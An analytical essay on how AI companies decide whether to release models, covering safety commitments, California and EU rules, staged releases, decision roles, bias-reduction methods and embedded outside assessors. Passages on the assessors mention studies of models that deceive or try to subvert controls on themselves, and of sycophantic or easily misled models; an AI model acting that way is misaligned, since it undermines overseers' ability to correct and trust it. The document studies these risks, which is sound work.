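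Critics raised the decision again in November 2026, in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Their main complaint was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the dropped commitment, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Competition in 2026 was predictable, and it is a weak reason to withdraw the promise to pause if the promise was made in 2023 to restrain the company under such pressure. Anthropic could reply that in 2023 it had hoped other companies and governments would adopt similar rules, and that pausing alone would now leave the most capable models to less careful developers. Whether that is right depends on how much safer Anthropic's models are than its competitors', which outsiders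 can't easily judge.

In April, Anthropic added a line to the policy saying that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and in November it delayed the pretraining of a model. So it could still pause after dropping the commitment. But when a company pauses at its own discretion, outsiders have little idea whether it would do so if a pause were very expensive.

Anthropic had also departed from or loosened the policy in smaller ways. In 2024, it reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four lapses, including finishing one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, leaving basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability out of some evaluations, and using tests in one area that were not designed to show the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much less safe, and it responded to the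 late evaluations by extending the deadline to six months. That may have been sensible, because rushing makes tests worse, but the executives in the product experiments also changed a rule they had written themselves. Unlike them, Anthropic publishes its lapses and a marked-up copy of most revisions, so critics at least knew what it had changed.

### What California and the EU require

Laws can make it harder for a company to abandon its criteria. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The fine can reach $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company with billions in revenue. The state does not set a level of risk above which a developer must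 hold a model back.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from their most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice gives them one way to comply. Signatories agree to define in advance which risks they will accept, to put a model on the market only if its risks are acceptable, and to send regulators a report on the model. Each company still decides which risks are acceptable, subject to the regulators' scrutiny.

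OpenAI wrote its May 2026 framework to satisfy both sets of rules. The company says it will publish any material change to the framework, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. Under the EU code, it will update a model's report if it has reason to think its grounds for accepting the model's risk no longer hold, and at least every six months it will consider whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. A developer can therefore still loosen its criteria to release a model, but it has to disclose the change.

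When companies are legally required to follow their own frameworks, their lawyers have reason to prefer vague release criteria unless regulators insist on precise ones. A company that promises to hold back any model that fails more than 1% of tasks can break the law by releasing one that fails 1.2%, whereas a promise to make a holistic judgement is very hard to break.

### Buying evidence with a limited release

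A limited release can be one of the tests in the criteria. Suppose the developer in the release example first gives the model to customers who account for 5% of its expected use, and the gain and the harm shrink in proportion. With a 10% chance of a flaw, this stage has a positive value of 0.15. If it exposes 60% of flaws and raises no false alarms, the whole plan is worth about 6.4, compared with 5.9 for the laboratory test. If it exposes only 10%, the plan is worth 3.6, not much more than releasing to everyone at once. In this example, a limited release is worth more than the laboratory test only if it exposes more than about half of all flaws.

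The choice of customers therefore matters a great deal. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, including one that deals with cyber security. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

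Limiting a preview to trusted partners helps limit harm because they are unlikely to use the model for attacks, but this also makes their ordinary use weak evidence of what attackers would do with it. The preview could provide better evidence if the partners included security specialists who tried to misuse the model, or companies that reported how many weaknesses it found in their own systems. Apart from any evidence it provides, the preview could give defenders time to repair those weaknesses before attackers got the same tool.

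Before a limited release begins, the criteria should state who gets access, what the developer will measure, and which results would widen access, extend the preview or end it. Without these criteria, a company keen to launch may treat a few weeks without incident as proof of safety, and an official who fears blame may keep putting off approval of the next customer. O'Brien and Fleming's approach suits a release in several stages. The developer would need strong evidence to widen access early, but weaker evidence would be enough to stop.

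### Problems that nobody listed

Fixed criteria cover only the harms that someone thought of, and after the GPT-4o update OpenAI concluded that its evaluations would never catch everything. A long list of criteria may even add to this problem if meeting them all makes a team more confident in the model than the criteria justify.

Adding a rule for concerns outside the list is better than dropping the criteria. Without criteria, a developer is no better at noticing what it didn't think of and is more exposed to every bias described so far. In the release example, the chance of a flaw after a clear test is 2.4%. If expert testers then feel uneasy, and they do so three times as often about flawed models as about sound ones, the chance rises to 6.9%. That is below the release threshold of 14%, so their unease alone doesn't justify holding the model, but it is above 4%, so another test is worth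 running. Testing again before release is worth about 1.4 more than releasing at once, if the new test looks for whatever bothered the testers.

The criteria could therefore let a tester's unexplained concern delay a launch for a fixed time while someone investigates, without giving every tester a permanent veto. If testers feel uneasy about 20% of sound models, this would delay about one launch in five, and most of the delayed models would be sound. The delay would not be worthwhile if the developer could withdraw the model before it did most of its harm. OpenAI's promise goes further by allowing qualitative signals to block a launch. That makes sense for harms that are severe or hard to reverse, but a company that applied it to every update would hold back many useful ones.

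When a surprise occurs, the developer should add a test for it to the next model's criteria, as OpenAI did with sycophancy. Biyalogorsky and colleagues suggest that managers also write down how they might be wrong, which forces them to look at evidence against their plan. They warn that even this may not remove a bias that did not come from careful reasoning.

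## Choosing who decides and how objections are heard

Even with precise release criteria, people have to judge whether the evidence meets them, whether to override one, and whether a tester's unease justifies another week of work. A company can divide responsibility for these judgments into four roles: someone recommends, someone decides, someone may have the power to block the decision, and someone reviews it afterwards.

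### Roles at three companies

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several departments, recommends which safeguards a model needs. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can also halt a release. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it may review decisions about a model's next stage with the advisory group, so it is unclear whether the group considers every release.

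The advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026) regards a different part of those agreements as the most important. Under that part, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity when they make safety and security decisions. The rule addresses incentives by barring directors from considering profit, but a director who follows it can still be overconfident.

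Anthropic gives one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, formal responsibility for its policy. Before the company rewrote the policy in February 2026, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were adequate. Before release, they had to report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Staff could report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously.

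Google DeepMind relies on committees, including the internal body that approves its safety cases. Its February 2025 framework listed the AGI Safety Council among the bodies that could approve a plan for a model that had reached a warning level. At all three companies, most of the people who weigh the evidence work for the business that wants to launch. Boards are further from the pressure to launch, but they depend on employees for information.

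Each extra person who can block a release makes needless delay more likely, so this power should be given out carefully. Suppose three people estimate the chance of a flaw, with independent errors like those of the developers in the unilateralist's curse example. The table compares three rules for a model with an 8% chance of a flaw, which is worth releasing, and one with a 20% chance, which is not. Its last column assumes that the two kinds of model are equally common.

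| Rule | 8% model held back | 20% model released | Average value per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 15% | 17% | 1.5 |
| Any of the three can block | 38% | 0.5% | 1.4 |
| The average estimate decides | 3% | 5% | 2.0 |

Letting any one of the three people block a launch almost eliminates bad releases but holds back more than a third of the models worth releasing. That tradeoff makes sense if the harm would be catastrophic and irreversible. For other releases, averaging the three estimates works better, although much of the advantage depends on their errors being independent. If the three people rely on the same evaluations and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging holds back 10% of the better models and releases 12% of the worse ones.

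### A decision maker who did not start the project

In experiments by Boulding and colleagues, the most effective remedy was having someone new make the second decision. *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 Californian banks over nine years and similarly found that banks wrote off more bad loans after senior managers had left. Turnover among outside board members had no such effect.

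New managers may see bad loans more clearly, but they also have a selfish reason to write them off early, while they can still blame their predecessors. The bank study cannot separate these explanations, because the new managers were not assigned at random. An executive who takes over a half-finished model might also cancel it early so that the blame falls on their predecessor.

The benefit at an AI company is likely to be modest for other reasons too. Attempts to replicate Staw's original finding about personal responsibility have had mixed results, and if responsibility has little effect, replacing the responsible person won't help much. Arkes and Blumer found that outsiders can still give weight to sunk costs. Outsiders can also misread an alarm, and they usually know less about the model than the people who built it.

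A company can still use the project leader's knowledge by having them present the evidence and answer questions while another executive decides. This is easy to arrange, since large developers already have several executives who could decide. But the other executive's bonus may also depend on the launch date, in which case changing who decides doesn't remove the incentive to release.

### Judging people on reasoning or on results

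Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared ways of getting people to stop backing a product after poor results. Students who expected to be judged on how they made their decision put less additional money into the failing product than students who expected to be judged on the outcome. People judged on outcomes have a reason to gamble on a recovery, because only a recovery can show that their first choice was right.

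*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of the wider research, concluded that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People think more self-critically if they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know and which cares about accuracy and how they reached their judgement. If they learn this after committing themselves, they tend to look for arguments that defend their decision. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to agree with it. Both problems arise when a release review begins after the chief executive has announced a date.

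Judging people on results can still work when there are enough results. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament on world events. Forecasters judged on their accuracy made better forecasts than those judged on their reasoning, and the gap grew over time, but those judged on their reasoning shared more useful knowledge with others. Forecasters judged on a mixture of the two kept some of both benefits.

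The tournament gave each forecaster many questions with clear answers, but a major release gives an executive only one result, which may depend mostly on luck. An AI company could therefore score testers' forecasts of individual evaluation results for accuracy, and judge the executive's release decision by the reasoning behind it. Reviewers should read that reasoning before they learn how the launch went, to avoid outcome bias.

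The remedy can also make reviewers too cautious, especially if the company notices only their bad approvals. Suppose a safety reviewer loses 6 when a model they approved turns out to be flawed and gains nothing when it turns out to be sound. The reviewer's threshold is then 0, so it is in their interest to block every model, whatever the tests find. With a gain of 0.1 for each sound release, the threshold rises to 1.6%, and the reviewer would still block a model with the 2.4% chance of a flaw that remains after a clear test. A gain of 0.2 raises the threshold to 3.2%, and the reviewer would approve that model. A company that hires cautious reviewers to offset eager executives relies on two errors to cancel out. It would do better to review a sample of held models as carefully as it reviews bad launches.

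### Estimates before discussion

If the most senior person speaks first, the others may adjust their estimates before sharing them. Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions and let some of them see other people's answers before answering again. The answers moved closer together, but the group's average did not become more accurate. The agreement also made the students more confident, so a team whose estimates converge during discussion may wrongly think that further testing has little value.

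Group discussion can fail to bring out facts that only one member knows. In a *hidden profile* experiment, researchers give some facts to everyone and others to only one member, so the group can find the best option only by combining them. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) analyzed 65 studies and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. The groups with divided information spent most of their time on facts that everyone already knew.

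This could easily happen in a release decision. A tester may have seen odd behaviour in long conversations, a security engineer may know that a monitor failed for two days, and a lawyer may know that a large customer plans to use the model for medical advice. None of these facts alone would stop the launch.

Writing down estimates privately preserves the differences between people, but reading the estimates out at the start of the meeting could make the discussion worse. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) found that people who first learned the other members' preferences paid less attention to the facts that followed and were less likely to find the best option. The chair should therefore collect the estimates before the meeting and reveal them only after people have shared what they know.

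These experiments used problems with a known correct answer and mostly involved students who had just met. AI staff have worked together for months and may already know one another's opinions, which would make a private estimate less independent. But writing down an estimate takes only minutes and leaves a record for later investigators.

### Premortems and devil's advocates

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem, in which people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why. They had 178 people each use one of several methods to assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than a general critique or a list of pros and cons did.

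Lower confidence is useful only if people were too confident to begin with, and the experiment did not measure whether their judgements became more accurate. An experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) examined the length and type of people's explanations, but did not check whether the explanations were correct. The psychologist Gary Klein, who developed the premortem, nevertheless cited it in 2007 as the source of a popular claim that imagining a failure as certain makes people 30% better at identifying its correct causes.

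A premortem could also strengthen the fear of regret. After 20 minutes of describing headlines about a disaster, a team may hold back a model that was well under its threshold. The obvious correction is to have the team also imagine that it held the model back and that this was a mistake. No experiment appears to have tested the two exercises together, though the second takes only a few more minutes.

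A devil's advocate is someone a group appoints to argue against its preferred option. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people who heard such a critique made better decisions than people who received only an expert's recommendation. Real disagreement seems to work better. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all the members favoured the same option, while in others one member preferred a different one. Groups usually asked for more articles supporting their preference than opposing it, and a genuine dissenter reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did.

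This experiment resembles a release meeting more than most do, because its participants worked in companies and public organisations and were choosing what evidence to read. A team can easily discount a colleague who is only playing a part. It is better to find someone who actually doubts the launch and give that person time to speak. Some expert testers of the April 2025 GPT-4o update had such doubts, so the company needed to investigate their concern more than it needed a more forceful opponent.

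### Comparison with past launches

People who plan a project tend to think about its details and ignore how similar projects went. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. On average, they expected to take 34 days and took 56. In a later experiment in the paper, students made more realistic forecasts when they had to connect their past experience to the current task. Recalling the past without making that connection did not help much.

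Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, found that less than an hour of training improved the accuracy scores of people forecasting world events by 6% to 11%. The training taught them to start with how often similar events had happened, but it also covered other skills, so that skill may explain only part of the gain.

AI developers have few past launches to compare, and five good releases in a row would rule out only flaw rates above about 45%. Developers can learn more by including smaller updates, near misses and competitors' launches, although cases that differ more from the present model are less relevant. Past cases may be most useful for questions with more data, such as how often late repairs take longer than engineers predicted, or how often expert testers' unease came before a real problem.

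A run of harmless launches can make people overconfident, so the record should also describe how each new model differs from earlier ones and whether anyone would have noticed if an earlier launch had done harm.

### Outside assessors

Outside researchers have tested OpenAI's models for years. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason for inviting them. In September 2026, after Anthropic had promised independent evaluators the access an employee would have, Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations for assessors to work inside OpenAI.

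Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will look in training, tests and internal use for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. It will also check whether a model's written reasoning would reveal such behaviour. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the team will see relevant code, data and training results, and can question intermediate versions of models. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it looks bad.

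Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out confidential evidence, and Apollo may explain how this affects its conclusions. According to terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, will examine bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. They have provisionally agreed on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help find and correct faults during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's work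 is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's, although it will also publish findings.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has published the fullest terms. From early December, its staff will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's alignment evaluations catch faults such as deception. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, they will see a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, along with the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on any requests for further access, but Transluce will publish its requests and whether OpenAI granted them. Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace.

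Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board receives the complete version. A release decision concerns a model the public does not yet have, so under these terms the public could not learn of a problem before launch, though the committee could.

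Critics argue that this falls far short of Altman's promise, and Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, so the people most likely to know about a suppressed warning cannot discuss it in depth with Apollo unless their employer is involved.

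OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Security is a fair reason for some limits, since unrestricted access for dozens of outsiders would make theft or leaks more likely. But security does not explain why METR's study covers less than METR proposed in October, which Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also criticises.

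thezvi makes a more important objection for release decisions, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A follow-up by Transluce, planned for early 2027, may come closer, because OpenAI intends to provide information on how evaluation results affect releases. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also criticised the terms. The company reportedly dismissed them for sharing information improperly during work with outsiders, which could discourage other employees from speaking frankly to assessors, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

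A report of no flaws is weaker evidence when the assessor had limited access. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a flaw, and an assessor with full access would find 80% of flaws and raise no false alarms. If that assessor finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 2.2%. If restrictions mean the assessor would find only 30% of flaws, it falls only to 7.2%. OpenAI's executives should therefore read each report together with its list of refused requests. Under the published terms, none of the assessors can block a release.

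### AI advisers

Assessors and developers increasingly use AI to read more evidence than people could. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR staff and a researcher from another organisation spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Although AI advisers have no careers to protect, they may still show some of the biases that affect people.

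In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) ran versions of Staw's investment problem 6,500 times with o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. In 2,000 of these trials the model decided alone, splitting $20 million between two divisions of a company. It gave a division it had chosen earlier $4.65 million on average if that division then did badly, and $14.41 million if it did well. It gave a failing division slightly more, $5.18 million, when a predecessor had made the first choice. Staw found the reverse in people.

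In another 2,000 trials, o4-mini advised a human executive. It never supported a plan to put more money into a failing division, but it also supported only 5.6% of plans to put more into a successful one, so its lack of support for the failing division is weak evidence of good judgement.

The results changed when two copies of the model discussed the decision over three rounds of messages. They kept backing the failing division in 46% of trials when one was in charge and the other only advised, and in 99% when they were equals. These figures come from just 500 trials and count how often the pair escalated, whereas the trials with a single model measured how much money it gave. In the remaining 2,000 trials, o4-mini played an executive who had championed the failing division for two decades and whose savings and reputation depended on it. It gave that division 69% of the money on average.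 Because the executive had a strong personal reason to continue, these trials tested incentives as much as sunk costs.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability instead of text, on a sunk-cost problem from Arkes and Blumer and an edited version of it. In all 2,000 responses, Jev chose not to invest. Earlier spending still raised its stated probability of investing, from 1% to between 6% and 7% in the original problem and from 0% to about 9% in the edited one. A company that looked only at Jev's choices would see no bias, but one that used the probabilities in a further calculation could get a wrong answer in a close case.

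Familiar problems can also make a model look more reliable than it is. Jev answered a well-known probability question correctly in all 500 responses, but when Imperatrice and colleagues changed the details, it was wrong in all 500. Developers should therefore test an AI adviser on new cases that resemble their own decisions.

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) measured whether a model abandons a failing line of work. Their agents searched small collections of invented documents for an answer. Xiao and Yu started some agents with a history of ten steps that led nowhere, and others with a neutral history of the same length. Eight of the nine models they tested were less likely to change strategy after the failed steps than after the neutral ones. The drop was between 4 and 17 percentage points for seven of these models and 64 points for the eighth,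 Qwen3-Next.

No money was at stake, so this is better evidence of persistence than of a wish to avoid waste. Telling the agent that someone else had done the earlier work made no detectable difference. So for an AI adviser, the equivalent of bringing in a new decision maker is probably starting a fresh session without the failed history.

Xiao and Yu also found that a user's opinion can mislead an agent. When the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it, the accuracy of two GPT-5.6 models fell by more than 40 points, while three Claude models showed no detectable drop. Telling agents to look for evidence against their leading answer raised one model's accuracy by 30 points and lowered another's by 10. The order of search results affected nearly every model, but the effect mostly disappeared when the agents received all the evidence in full at the start.

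A developer that wants an AI opinion on a release should supply all the evidence but leave out the team's own view and the cost of training. It should ask several different models separately instead of letting copies of one model discuss the decision. The developer's own models are poor advisers on the release because they may share the flaw the developer is looking for.

### A procedure for the release meeting

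The procedure below uses the remedies that have at least some experimental support. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence on AI releases or timed its steps, so the times are rough estimates for a group of eight.

| Step | What people do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prepare the file | Someone outside the project collects the criteria, test results, gaps in the evidence, outside reports and outcomes of past launches, and leaves out the cost of training | One day for one person |
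| 2. Estimate privately | Everyone reads the file and sends the chair a chance of a flaw, the size of the harm, and a test result that would change their mind | 75 minutes each |
| 3. Share facts | Each person adds what the others may not know, and nobody states a preference | 30 minutes |
| 4. Imagine two mistakes | The group explains a harmful launch, then a sound model wrongly held back | 20 minutes |
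| 5. Hear real disagreement | The chair shows the estimates, and the people with the highest and lowest explain theirs | 15 minutes |
| 6. Estimate again | Everyone revises privately, and the group compares releasing, holding, limited release and further testing | 10 minutes |
| 7. Decide | An executive who did not lead the project decides and writes down the reasons, and anyone can send an objection to the board | 15 minutes |
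| 8. Review | People who were not at the meeting judge the reasoning before they learn the outcome, for held models as well as released ones | One hour, three months later |

The review meeting lasts 90 minutes, and the steps before it take about 30 hours of staff time in total. That is very little compared with the cost of a major release, though the preparation may delay the launch by two or three days. For a small update that the company can withdraw within hours, the file, the private estimates and a written decision are probably enough.

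If the second-round estimates still fall on both sides of the release threshold, the group should look at the test results that people named in step 2. If a result would change several people's minds, the group should consider running that test before launch. If no result would change anyone's mind, the disagreement is probably about how to value the harm, and the executive should record which value the decision uses.
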